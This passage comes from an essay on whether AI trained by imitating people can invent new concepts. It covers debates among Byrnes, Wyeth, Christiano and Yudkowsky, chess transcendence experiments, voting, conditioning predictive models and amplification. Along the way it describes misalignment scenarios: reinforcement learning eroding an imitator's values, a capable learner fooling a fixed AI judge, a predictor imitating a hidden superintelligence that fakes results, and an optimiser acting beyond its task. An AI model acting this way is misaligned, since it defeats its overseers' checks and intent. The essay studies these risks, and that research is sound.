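But students learn linear algebra largely from words, so the narrowness of the channel cannot be the whole problem. The argument depends on whether any text could give a model a usable idea of a matrix within its first few layers, early enough for the remaining layers to work out eigenvectors. Byrnes believes that no such text exists. The participant thought one could plausibly exist for a model in the near future, especially if reinforcement learning taught the model to write explanations suited to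 itself and to notice when one had failed. The participant conceded that current models were bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. If reinforcement learning is the only way to teach this skill, a model trained purely to imitate would still lack it.

Another participant said that Byrnes was blaming imitation for a fault of the transformer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers whether it is trained to copy people or to pursue a reward. Recurrent networks avoid this limit by updating an internal state at each step and carrying it to the next. Byrnes agreed that in principle a state of a billion numbers could do the job of another learner's billion weights. He doubted that training would ever find such a network, or that anyone could run it without wasting many orders of magnitude of computation. Published attempts to train networks on records of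 other programs learning have not persuaded him.

Byrnes has also said he believes, more broadly, that no form of training, including reinforcement learning, can teach a frozen network to be a continual learner. His argument is therefore more about frozen weights than about imitation. AlphaZero would also stop improving if its engineers froze its weights. Byrnes has given a reason to expect a typical imitator to stop improving, but not a reason to think that human-like choices themselves hinder the formation of new concepts.

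### From Elo 2500 to 3500

Byrnes used a different thought experiment in a 2025 exchange with Cole Wyeth. Wyeth had proposed having a person take carefully filtered advice from a slightly smarter AI, then using imitation learning to copy the person and adviser together. Byrnes objected that the copy would not be able to learn. He got the reply that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too. Byrnes answered that one could say the same about an imitation of AlphaZero.

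Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. If one player is rated $d$ points below another, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

A rating of 2500 is grandmaster level, and 3500 is far beyond any human. With a gap of 1,000 points, the grandmaster's expected score under the rating formula is about 0.3 per cent, or one point in 317 games.

In the thought experiment, engineers train AlphaZero by self-play from scratch to a rating of 2500 and stop. They give an ordinary transformer any data they like from this training, including snapshots of AlphaZero at every level. Then they freeze the transformer and ask it to continue the trend. Byrnes felt very strongly that it could not play at 3500, as AlphaZero would have after millions more games.

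He agreed that distillation, training a second network to reproduce what the first does, would easily copy AlphaZero at any one level of skill. The process of improvement is much harder to copy. In Byrnes's description, AlphaZero runs a network with 30 million weights thousands of times for each move, uses the result of the game to adjust the weights, and repeats this about 50 million times. The record of its play up to a rating of 2500 shows which moves stronger versions chose. From that record, a transformer might pick up the direction of improvement and go a little further. But the moves of a 3500-rated player depend on facts about chess that no version in the record had discovered. AlphaZero learns such facts by playing more games and adjusting to the results.

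The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that a language model could do this by writing the search out as text. Gwern's example was Go, whose board has 361 points. The model writes down a position and estimates how good a move at each point would be. It then writes out the 210 positions that follow from its 14 best moves and the 14 best replies to each. At one unit of text per point and one per estimate, these take about 152,000 units, which fits in the 200,000-unit context of a large model at the time. If a move turns out better than it looked, the model raises the estimate for that move and rewrites the original position with the correction. Training on the corrected text improves the model's next estimates. The model then moves to a later position, and when the game ends it begins a new one.

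Byrnes did not particularly disagree with any of this. He had meant only that something has to update an AI's weights as it runs, which Gwern's scheme does, and not that the AI needs AlphaZero's search procedure. The scheme shows that the update can be very simple. It uses the same objective as imitation training, predicting the next piece of text, but the text is the model's own conclusion after looking ahead. In the long run the rules of the game determine which conclusions survive, and nothing in the scheme keeps the play human-like.

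At first Wyeth also called the claim about the frozen transformer certainly false. Byrnes then compared it to humanity's progress on nanomachine design, from knowing nothing about it in 1900 to being somewhat confused about it in 2025. Wyeth thought a future imitator could plausibly continue that progress to a clear understanding, and Byrnes asked why that should work if the chess version fails. Wyeth said he had not realised that Byrnes meant future imitation systems in both cases, and that they would succeed at chess too, given a simulator to play in and about as many games as AlphaZero would need.

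The parallel with AlphaZero is imperfect because a record of its moves contains none of its search, whereas people write down a lot about how they learn, including false starts and advice on method. Byrnes considered a similar point in the discussion under his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He expects that even a language model that had read the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory would pick up only the subject and the usual beginners' misconceptions, not the ability to make sense of unfamiliar subjects well enough to invent a new one.

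### An imitator that goes on learning

Wyeth had in mind better algorithms, still trained only to imitate, rather than a separate learning system attached to an imitator. They would imitate a person accurately for longer, and would learn because the people they imitate learn. Language models already adapt for a while to what they read. He thought the most direct improvement would make them adapt for longer, with the same objective of predicting what comes next.

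They returned to the subject after Byrnes argued, in a March 2026 post, that if the only way to copy a learner is to run its learning algorithm, then doing so is no longer imitation learning. Wyeth disagreed, because a system could come to run that algorithm through imitation. Training would compare the system with a human, and the trained system would update itself as it worked, either by changing its weights or through a sufficiently rich internal state. He doubted that written notes would be enough.

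Byrnes restated this as searching a family of learning algorithms with adjustable settings for the one that behaves most like a given person. He agreed that this could work in principle, provided someone had written down such a family and it included human learning. Wyeth accepted the restatement and granted that engineers would need a very good continual learning algorithm before they began, though he thought imitation might then find a better one.

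This greatly narrows the disagreement. If Wyeth is right, imitation can make an AI's ability to learn more like a person's, but the AI must first get that ability some other way. Byrnes thinks copying the way a human learns would require reverse-engineering the brain. Human behaviour would then be useful mainly for adjusting a design that engineers already had.

Wyeth may not think this first step is very far away. He described himself as a prolific advocate of the view that in-context learning will not be enough without weight updates, but said that reasoning from this view had made his predictions worse. He now weakly prefers to bet that small changes will be enough, such as occasionally training a model on its own reasoning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes several such methods. One trains a model to make the same predictions without a document in its context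 as it makes with the document there, which moves what it has learned into its weights. According to the essay, cost and technical difficulty often hold these methods back more than any inadequacy in the methods, but it leaves open whether they solve the problem.

Byrnes agrees that a model training on its own conclusions would learn continually, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could form useful new concepts this way. If he is wrong, such models could make discoveries after all, and his next objection is about safety.

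### What added learning does to the safety case

Suppose engineers train an agent to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are always kind to the ghosts, then improve it by reinforcement learning with the game's score as its reward. Eating ghosts earns points, so Byrnes expects the kindness to disappear quickly. The argument that imitation is safe applied to the agent only before the reinforcement learning began.

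A pure imitator may be safe, but in Byrnes's view it lacks people's open-ended ability to learn, so it cannot do much of what designers want it for. Adding a learning system may restore that ability, but the behaviour would then no longer come only from imitation, and someone would have to show that the added learning will not change the system's goals.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* puts the dilemma more generally. When an AI does something impressive, its success needs an explanation, since random actions would almost never succeed. Byrnes sees only two that work in practice. Either the AI copies skilled humans, or it searches for actions that bring about some result. He expects this kind of search to make an AI ruthless by default, because it favours whatever works. He also thinks only this kind of search can take an AI far beyond its human training data.

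In the discussion he defended this with a thought experiment in which developers seal millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years, hoping to find new sciences when they open it. To build on their discoveries, the models would need updates to their weights, and something would have to decide which ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, Byrnes expects their errors would accumulate until the whole system went wrong. So the choice would have to depend on results. Over time, the original human text would account for less and less of what the models did.

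Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that human text matters so much for safety because imitation training turns human habits, including decent ones, directly into behaviour. A reward-driven agent, by contrast, might watch a man queue for ice cream and learn how to get ice cream, but watching him would not make it want to queue or care about him.

Byrnes used partly invented numbers to estimate how much of current models' ability comes from imitation. An untrained network might produce a difficult proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Imitation raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI feedback then raises it to 1 per cent, and training on checkable answers to 30 per cent. In bits, imitation contributes about 156 and the later training about 8. But most of the 156 bits would be needed just to produce readable mathematical prose, while the last 8 turn a model that almost never finds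 the proof into one that often does. The bit counts are therefore weak evidence about which kind of training supplies new ideas.

Some people who replied to Byrnes did not accept that an AI's human character has to fade as it learns. One pointed out that people interpret new experience through the values they already hold, which often strengthens those values. Developers could also keep training the AI's character while it learned. Byrnes answered that such training works today because, in human writing, someone who promises to be honest usually is. The further a model drifts from that writing, the less reason there is to expect the promise to have the same effect. A fixed AI judge would not drift, but a capable learner might find ways to fool it. His objections are reasonable, but how much of the human character survives would depend on the mixture of training, and he does not measure this.

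Wyeth would resolve the dilemma by keeping imitation as the only objective. The system would then learn the way a person does, so the safety argument would still apply to the system after it had learned. He expects the obstacles to be much the same as those to continual learning in general, and sees no fundamental reason why imitation should lag far behind. He adds that if no AI ever learns to cope with unfamiliar situations, there is much less to fear from AI.

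Byrnes replied that other systems could learn to cope even if imitators never did. If no human had ever played Go, there would have been nobody to imitate, but AlphaZero could still have mastered the game. Wyeth conceded that developers might find learning methods that do not carry over to imitation, and that language models might begin improving themselves before faithful imitation was possible.

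Even a faithful imitator would eventually have no human example to follow. When Byrnes asked why one could not simply run a million fast copies of a person, Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate anyone faithfully for a thousand years, since nobody has lived that long and the right answer is unclear.

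## The case that good imitators can discover as much as humans or more

People invent formalisms. Cayley developed the algebra of matrices, and someone invented writing, without an existing example to copy. Defenders of imitation conclude that a system that never invented anything would be a bad imitation of people.

This argument is limited because an imitator could fail to produce new formalisms and still do almost as well in training. Suppose a community of mathematicians produces an important new formalism about once a decade, at random times. The chance that it goes a whole century without one is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. If an imitation of that community ran for a century and produced nothing new, that would be about 14.4 bits of evidence that it differed from the original. But training compares an imitator with people over pages of text, not centuries. Spread over the century's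 36,500 days, 14.4 bits is about 0.0004 bits a day, which would be too small to notice among the errors a model makes in every paragraph.

The defenders are right about what a perfect imitation would do, but training puts almost no direct pressure on a model to become inventive. It would have to learn to be inventive from smaller things that people do often, such as trying a notation or dropping an approach that isn't working. If it does, and if it can keep learning over years (which Byrnes doubts), it should invent things about as often as people do. Defenders have four reasons to think it could do better than any one person it copies.

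### Speed and numbers

Cohen's plan in *Just Imitate Humans?* relied on running a very large number of imitators at much faster than human speed. If an imitator of Cayley as he was in 1841 ran a hundred times faster than he did, the seventeen years to his 1858 memoir would take it 62 days. A fast imitator could also work for the equivalent of centuries, longer than any human demonstrator lives.

Adding copies helps less than adding speed when each step depends on the one before. A thousand copies of Cayley could not have written the memoir in six days. Adding copies helps more when there are many ways to approach a problem, provided the copies differ. Suppose one mathematician in a hundred has the background that makes a certain idea possible. If engineers make a million copies of one mathematician picked at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies can have the idea.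 Copying a household of ten, as Cohen's plan might, raises the chance of including someone with that background from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Copying a thousand different people makes it nearly certain.

Cohen also imagined the copies working in a flexible management hierarchy, in which some would allocate resources and reorganise how the others communicate. Dividing up the work might let a group of copies think of things that no single copy could, but that is a separate question from how many copies there are. The operators would also freeze the policy once they were satisfied with it, so Byrnes's objection fully applies to this plan.

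### Pooling what many people know

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that training an AI to imitate people would not keep its abilities at the human level, and they treat this as a danger. Their reason is that developers train language models on almost all written text rather than on one person. Such a model could plan using broader knowledge than anyone has. It could also use software tools, write new ones, and search through more possibilities than any person could, as the Go program AlphaGo did in 2016. Millions of copies could exchange information much faster than people can speak or write. Bengio and colleagues think self-replication alone may be enough to take an imitator past human capabilities.

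Imitation itself supplies only the breadth of knowledge. Adding search can lead to moves that no person would make. The chess program Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), learned only from human games. With a search procedure added, it played like a grandmaster against opponents rated 2500. Its designers wanted it to match its opponents' skill, so they were not trying to find out how strong it could get. Chess also has fixed rules that let a program look ahead, and a mathematician inventing a formalism has no such rules.

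The benefit of pooling knowledge depends on who writes about what. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 30 per cent of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60 per cent. If each of them writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the combined text scores

$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.3=0.78$$

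which beats both. If they write equally about everything, the model scores 60 per cent and gains nothing. If each writes mostly about the other's subject, it does worse than either. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, makes the same point with the remark that such a model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologist.

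*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can know more than the experts it imitates. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs of facts about fictional people and places, and the facts fell into 5,000 areas of expertise. In one experiment each expert had 1 per cent of the facts right, yet a small language model trained on their writing was almost perfectly accurate. This required many experts who wrote mostly about what they knew.

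A harder experiment tested the model on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in and another might know that country's capital, and the model would have to name the capital. The model answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it got over 60 per cent right.

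An imitator trained on many sources can therefore answer questions that none of those sources could answer alone, but in this experiment the training text already contained both halves of every answer. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Averaging out individual mistakes

An imitator of many people can also be more reliable than any of them. The principle is old: *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) traces it to Condorcet in 1785 and Galton in 1907. Suppose a chess position offers one good move and one tempting blunder, and each player independently finds the good move with probability $p=0.6$. If an odd number $N$ of players vote, the chance that the good move wins is

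$$P=\sum_{k>N/2}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

A majority vote of five players is right 68 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 players is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a game depends on ten such positions, a single player gets all ten right in about one game in 165, while the vote of 101 players does so in about four games out of five.

A model trained on many players' games can act like a vote among them. Its prediction for a position is roughly the average of the players' move probabilities, so its most likely move is the one that would get the most votes. Engineers control how strongly the model favours that move by choosing a temperature, $\tau$, then raising every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 squares them before rescaling, and 0.001 makes the model almost always play its most likely move.

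Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a low temperature is necessary for this kind of improvement. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator of $k$ equally represented players has the policy $\bar f=\frac1k\sum_i f_i$. Its expected score $R$ in a set of positions is then the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

An average cannot be larger than the largest value in it. The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, so it does not rule out gains like those from the lawyer and the cryptographer, who each write more about their own subject.

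They then trained transformers on human games from a database of about a billion played on Lichess, an online chess site. They removed games with players rated above 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models received the games only as text, with no board, rules or reward for playing well. To establish each model's rating, they had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

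At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This put the model capped at 1000 about 500 points above the best players it had learned from, and by the Elo formula it should score about 95 per cent against them. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Across 100 games by this model, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

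The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspected that its training games were not varied enough. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. They explained that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that this comparison does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Presumably players rated 1500 also have gaps in their understanding that most of them share, which a vote among them cannot correct.

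These results show that an imitator can outperform its demonstrators, but not that it can outperform the best humans, since many people are rated far above 1500. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts or reason abstractly in new ways.

Later work shows that averaging can be powerful but narrow. Abreu and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated experts only 20 per cent of the facts and scattered their errors at random. The model trained on these experts answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on the right answer to each question, which was enough because the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong answers. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested chess models on boards unlike those in their training. The models could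 apply familiar rules, but they seemed to have memorised strategies that they could not always adapt, even to puzzles that were in some sense easier.

### Why averaging suppresses a correct minority

Now suppose that the best move in a position is a sacrifice that only one player in ten sees, while the rest prefer a safe-looking capture. The sacrifice wins a vote among three randomly picked players 2.8 per cent of the time, among five 0.9 per cent of the time, and among 101 about one time in $10^{24}$. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general result that, as the number of votes grows, the chance that the correct answer beats a given wrong one goes to 1 if the correct answer is more likely, and to 0 if the wrong one is.

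A new idea nearly always starts as a minority view. If the geometers of 1844 had voted on whether to leave the basic elements of an algebra undefined, they would almost certainly have voted against Grassmann. The setting that lets a model play better chess than the players it imitates would therefore make it worse at producing such ideas, because it works like a vote and discards unusual answers, whether they are mistakes or insights.

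Minorities are often right, even on questions with known answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) had language models debate 1,754 questions and then vote. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those. Voting gave the right answer to 74.3 per cent of all the questions. A judge who always knew when to side with the minority would have got 84.3 per cent right.

Several projects try to recover these answers. The method in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) overturns a vote among 16 answers only if enough of eight additional responses agree on a different one. The additional responses can come from the same model, another model or running programs. In one example, a competition problem, the vote was for 9, but seven programs returned 83 and overrode it. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to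 combine the candidate solutions. Both methods suit problems whose answers somebody can check, but Grassmann's readers could not check his work by running a program.

Engineers can also counter averaging without any checking, by supplying the opening steps of an unusual line of thought, which are the steps averaging suppresses most. After a few odd moves from an eccentric, a good predictor assigns more probability to further odd moves. If the text already reads like Grassmann, a good model's most likely continuation is what Grassmann would write, even at a very low temperature.

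### Predicting people who have not existed

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this into a general method. It treats a language model as a predictor of which texts the world would contain. A prompt is evidence that a certain text exists, and the model infers from it what sort of world would contain that text and how it would continue. The text can be invented. For example, engineers could show the model a record of a researcher starting a project, followed by the heading of that researcher's report from a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to infer what the researcher would have done during that year.

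The prompt can describe a researcher who is better than anyone alive, or who belongs to an imaginary team that works undisturbed for years. This would greatly improve an ideal predictor's chance of completing a long chain of steps. Suppose one attempt in a million at some discovery succeeds. If the prompt contains convincing evidence that this attempt succeeded, an ideal predictor would write out a successful attempt the first time, because the discovery was made in most of the possible worlds where that evidence exists.

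A real model, however, can write the memoir only if it can compute what the memoir would say. If it can't, it will probably write something that merely sounds important. Conditioning keeps the imitator from copying an unlucky or mediocre person, but it does not add any ability that the model lacks.

Chess offers a simple example. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a program that predicts which moves people will make. Its predictions matched 57.1 per cent of the moves in a standard test. Users tell it the players' ratings, and it represents each rating as a mixture of two learned settings, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. The strongest humans are rated around 3000, but one could ask Maia-3 to play like a person rated 4000. This would set the mixture 80 per cent of the way from the first setting to the second. Nobody has ever played at that level,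 so Maia-3 would only be extending a straight line, and there would be no human moves to compare with its own.

Hubinger and colleagues hold that conditioning stops being safe beyond what they call the "max human" level, which covers any task that a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. This is because a good predictor, asked for work that no conceivable human society could produce, would treat the work as written by an AI and predict what that AI would write.

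Asking a model for a very advanced result can be dangerous even if people could produce it. Suppose the model gives a one-in-a-million chance that people will produce a certain result by next year, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a hidden superintelligent AI already exists and would fake it. If engineers put the result in the prompt, the AI becomes about a hundred times as likely as people to be the author, and about 99 per cent of the model's predictions will imitate the AI. Asking for a slightly more modest result can therefore be much safer.

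This also limits how far engineers can extend the method by repeating it. They might have the model predict a year of research, put the result into the next prompt as if it had appeared overnight, and ask for another year. But a year's worth of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and the improbability compounds with each round. Hubinger and colleagues prefer to run many separate predictions in parallel, each reasonably likely on its own. This works better for problems that divide into independent parts than for developing a new formalism, where each step tends to depend on the one before.

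Their limit applies to what engineers can safely ask for. A predictor might well be able to produce work beyond the human level, but it would then no longer be imitating a person, so the safety argument for imitation would not cover it.

### Concepts that no human could reach

The hardest question for the defenders is whether there are useful concepts that no human could reach. Cunningham distinguishes grades of superhuman performance. An imitator can reach some of the lower grades, such as beating the average person or the best person overall, by reducing noise and combining expertise. The highest grade requires beating the best person on each question. He thinks this would take more, such as combining people's knowledge to answer questions that none of them could, or better assumptions about what patterns to expect.

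*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the answer depends on the subject. An advanced AI is unlikely to need a strange concept of a dog, because the features people use may already be about the best for telling dogs from other things. But in mathematics and fundamental physics, people keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones, and the essay argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would very likely go on doing so. It compares us to people in AD 500 meeting a modern physicist with a load of electronics.

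The comparison supports the defenders as much as their critics. The physicist's concepts would have baffled everyone in AD 500, but people with much the same brains reached them within 1,500 years. A faithful imitation of humanity, run for long enough, could presumably do the same. A concept would be out of reach only if reaching it took a long series of steps that nobody had any reason to take, or if it required holding more in mind than a person can manage even with notation and computers. Such concepts may well exist, though people might still be able to learn some of them from a machine, as grandmasters have learned chess ideas from AlphaZero.

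Cunningham suggests that an imitator might acquire such a concept without anyone noticing. Suppose its training text includes many observations of the planets, which follow a cycle that no astronomer has recognised. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as an astronomer would, mistakes included. But if it has to complete a report that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", its best prediction is what the observer actually saw, and it may predict this better than any astronomer could. In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing this. If one did, and someone asked it about the cycle, its answer would still be that there was no known pattern, because an astronomer would say so. People would have to discover the cycle by collecting and studying the model's predictions.

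## Building new ideas from many short human steps

Christiano proposed training an AI to imitate a person who has earlier AIs to help, because he thought it a mistake to imitate a person working alone. An AI that imitates this combination should be able to do more than the person alone. Engineers can then give the new AI to the person as a better helper, train another AI to imitate the two together, and repeat. If this works, imitation can produce an AI more capable than any individual, even though every small decision is one that a person would have made.

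### One round of amplification and distillation

Suppose engineers have trained a model to imitate a human personal assistant. It schedules meetings and writes emails about as well as she does. It has no ability that she lacks, but it runs faster and she can use many copies of it at once.

In amplification, a person takes on a task and delegates parts of it to copies of a model. In one of Christiano's examples, the question is whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, which the model can't answer by itself. The person asks a copy how people measure solubility, then asks how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms). She concludes that sugar is between five and six times as soluble.

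In distillation, engineers train a new model to give directly the answers that a person and copies of the current model reached together. The new model becomes the person's helper in the next round. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero, improved in a similar way. Its network suggested moves, a search that ran the network many times found better ones, and the network learned to predict the search's choices.

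The imitated group grows quickly. Suppose the first model is useless, and in each round one person works with two copies of the latest model. If the model after round $n$ does the work of $g_n$ people, then

$$g_n=1+2g_{n-1},\qquad g_0=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_n=2^n-1$$

After 10 rounds the model imitates a group of 1,023 people, and after 30 rounds a group of about a billion. Each round only requires one person working with two copies of the model at a time.

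These figures assume that distillation loses nothing. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, each round should produce a model stronger than the old one but much weaker than the amplified group. The FAQ also explains that in Christiano's full plan, imitation mainly gets each new model started, while most of the assurance of safety comes from rewarding the model for actions and explanations that the amplified group approves of. The argument that imitation is safe doesn't cover this reward-based training.

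### A person who can consult endless copies

Christiano, in *Humans consulting HCH*, described an idealised limit of this process. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". If $H(q,M)$ is Hugh's answer to question $q$ when he has machine $M$, one can build the limit up in stages:

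$$\text{HCH}_0(q)=H(q,\text{nothing}),\qquad \text{HCH}_{n+1}(q)=H(q,\text{HCH}_n)$$

The result depends on who Hugh is and how long each copy may work. If each copy has a day and asks ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. One participant in a discussion of HCH guessed that a tree of about this size could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. Another replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus.

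The optimistic guess was based on the assumption that copies could send each other pointers. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied such schemes, explains how these work. A pointer refers to a copy as it was at a particular moment, such as just after reading a long proof. Anyone who holds the pointer can question that copy as often as they like and can pass the pointer on. A short message can therefore give a worker access to far more material than the worker has time to read.

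Real systems would fall short of the limit. Christiano noted that practical versions cannot be more capable than the learning method that trains them, and that he did not know whether they would match it. He also thought that a more cautious human would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

### Whether workers with an hour each could invent linear algebra

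In one thought experiment, workers are arranged in a tree, and each knows what a good algebraist knew in 1841. Each works for an hour, and only what they write down is kept.

The workers seem capable of inventing the matrix itself. Someone asks a worker how to shorten calculations with systems of equations, and the worker suggests using one letter for a whole block of coefficients. Another worker, asked which rules of arithmetic these letters obey, finds that they can be multiplied but that the order matters. A third is asked whether such a letter can satisfy an equation, as a number can, and verifies Cayley's result for the two-by-two case well within the hour. The definition of a matrix is short, so each worker can understand everything the job requires. Thinking of that last question is the difficult part. Workers in a large tree can ask thousands of questions, but someone still has to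 recognise which answer is interesting.

The rest of linear algebra is harder to divide up because, as Byrnes pointed out, its concepts are explained in terms of one another. Suppose the explanation of an eigenvector uses three unfamiliar terms, the explanation of each of those uses three more, and this continues for five layers. If no term repeats, the worker has 363 terms to look up. At a minute each, this would take about six hours, but the worker has only one hour.

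Christiano considered a harder version of the problem, which was to write a very good textbook on general relativity using copies of a person who has never learned calculus, each with one day to work. It may be impossible to teach this person the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write correct sentences about the theory, and Christiano thought this sounded hard.

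*Amplification Discussion Notes*, from a conversation between Christiano, Wei Dai, Andreas Stuhlmüller and William Saunders, suggests how workers might begin. Stuhlmüller asked what they would do with the instruction "Gyre a farbled bleg", given data from which one could in principle learn the words. Christiano replied that they would ask what each word means and get back a large tree of properties, such as what kinds of things gyre and why someone might want them to. Other workers would propose definitions and compare them with examples of use. In such a system, the concept of an eigenvector would be a structure of written answers, and each worker would see only a small part of it.

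Distillation could also store the concept in the model's weights. A network trained to predict the tree's answers about eigenvectors must do so without looking up 363 terms, so training may favour an internal representation of the idea. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned to produce directly what had previously required a search. Each round also changes the weights, so Byrnes's objection to frozen models doesn't apply to the process as a whole, at least between rounds. But the model would then have a concept that no person had ever had, and the people involved might be unable to tell whether the model was using it for something they would approve of.

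### Yudkowsky's challenges

Yudkowsky raised a similar objection in 2018. He imagined workers who start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of a day, and then cease to exist. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone who didn't understand calculus use it in a design.

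The workers could follow written rules that amounted to running an advanced AI, but then their good intentions would not affect what the AI did. Yudkowsky called such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who doesn't understand Chinese but answers questions in it by following rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man can't use it to order the food he likes.

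Christiano replied that he was not assuming that a system made of trustworthy parts must be trustworthy. He thinks AI systems become dangerous when something in them optimises for the wrong result. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, then combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation. He agreed that amplification fails if this can't be done. He thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

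Yudkowsky also questioned what would keep the process improving. AlphaGo Zero's search can use the rules of Go to determine who won. Suppose instead that engineers have a network whose moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer, and they train a second network to produce directly what the first would produce after 100 steps. Repeating this will not keep improving play if the original network would stop improving however long it ran. Without the rules, the network has only its own estimate of how well it is playing. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he believed that even people with only short periods to think would eventually reach good enough answers.

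This disagreement matters a great deal for new formalisms. A group of workers can check a proof, but it must rely on its own taste to decide whether a definition is worth developing. If its taste improves with more thought, amplification can help it make substantial progress. If its taste never gets better than that of one worker with an hour to think, adding workers will mostly produce more of the mathematics they already liked.

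Yudkowsky also objected that imitating an expert exactly takes more ability than beating them. A Go program whose games a scholar couldn't tell from those of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, would be harder to build than one that could beat him. So an AI able to imitate people exactly might already be dangerously capable. Language models have since weakened this objection, because they imitate human writing very well and appeared long before any superintelligence.

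Yudkowsky still thought exact imitation was valuable. It is easy to reward a program for solving Rubik's cubes, but much harder to make sure it does nothing else, such as sending phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory. An exact copy of a person would avoid this problem, but he did not know how quickly that assurance would weaken as the copy became less exact. Christiano agreed but did not expect to have an exact copy, so he planned to have stronger overseers inspect how weaker models reach their decisions.

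In a later discussion, a critic argued that many copies of a person working for three months each cannot, in general, replace the same person working for six months. Some calculations can't be done much faster in parallel without exponentially more workers. If the copies work in sequence, each can use only what the previous one managed to write down. Having each copy act as a single logic gate in a computer could get around this, but it recreates Yudkowsky's problem, because a machine made of trustworthy gates can still be untrustworthy.

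### Knowledge that appears only at length

Wei Dai, who regards automating philosophy as among the hardest problems in AI safety, doubted that one can divide everything a person knows among many workers. In his analogy, a good translator knows many things, such as the connotations of a phrase, that come to mind only on reading a whole sentence or page. If each worker sees only a few words, none can use that knowledge, even though they all have it.

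Christiano had given a mathematical example of the same difficulty. Suppose a person's brain stores a random yes-or-no answer for every possible sequence of bits, and the only way to learn an answer is to read the sequence to the person at one bit per second. Workers who last an hour can each hear at most 3,600 bits, so no arrangement of them will reveal the answer for a sequence of 3,601. Christiano called a barrier like this an obstruction. He thought it would not matter if the answers were just random, but could put the system at a serious disadvantage if they contained information about how to predict or act well.

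A mathematician's sense of which formalism is worth pursuing could well be like this. Some of Grassmann's confidence in his undefined elements may have come from working with them for so long. If so, a thousand copies of Grassmann, each working for one hour, would not share it. But notes and pointers might let them build the same case in pieces, which Christiano's example rules out by design. How much mathematical judgement can be written down this way is an empirical question.

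Philosophy poses another problem because it has few tests comparable to checking a proof or running an experiment. The FAQ says that Christiano's plan does not aim to produce assistants that can make centuries' worth of philosophical progress. It also says that 1,000 competent people working together for ten years could make substantial progress on how to do philosophy, and that an assistant might provide similar benefits much sooner and more cheaply. This assumes that dividing the work into short tasks would preserve the benefits of such a team, which Wei Dai doubted. The FAQ acknowledges that an assistant might accidentally lead its user to almost any conclusion through steps the user approves of. It calls this risk potentially severe, but says a very capable human assistant would pose it too.

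### Experiments with isolated steps

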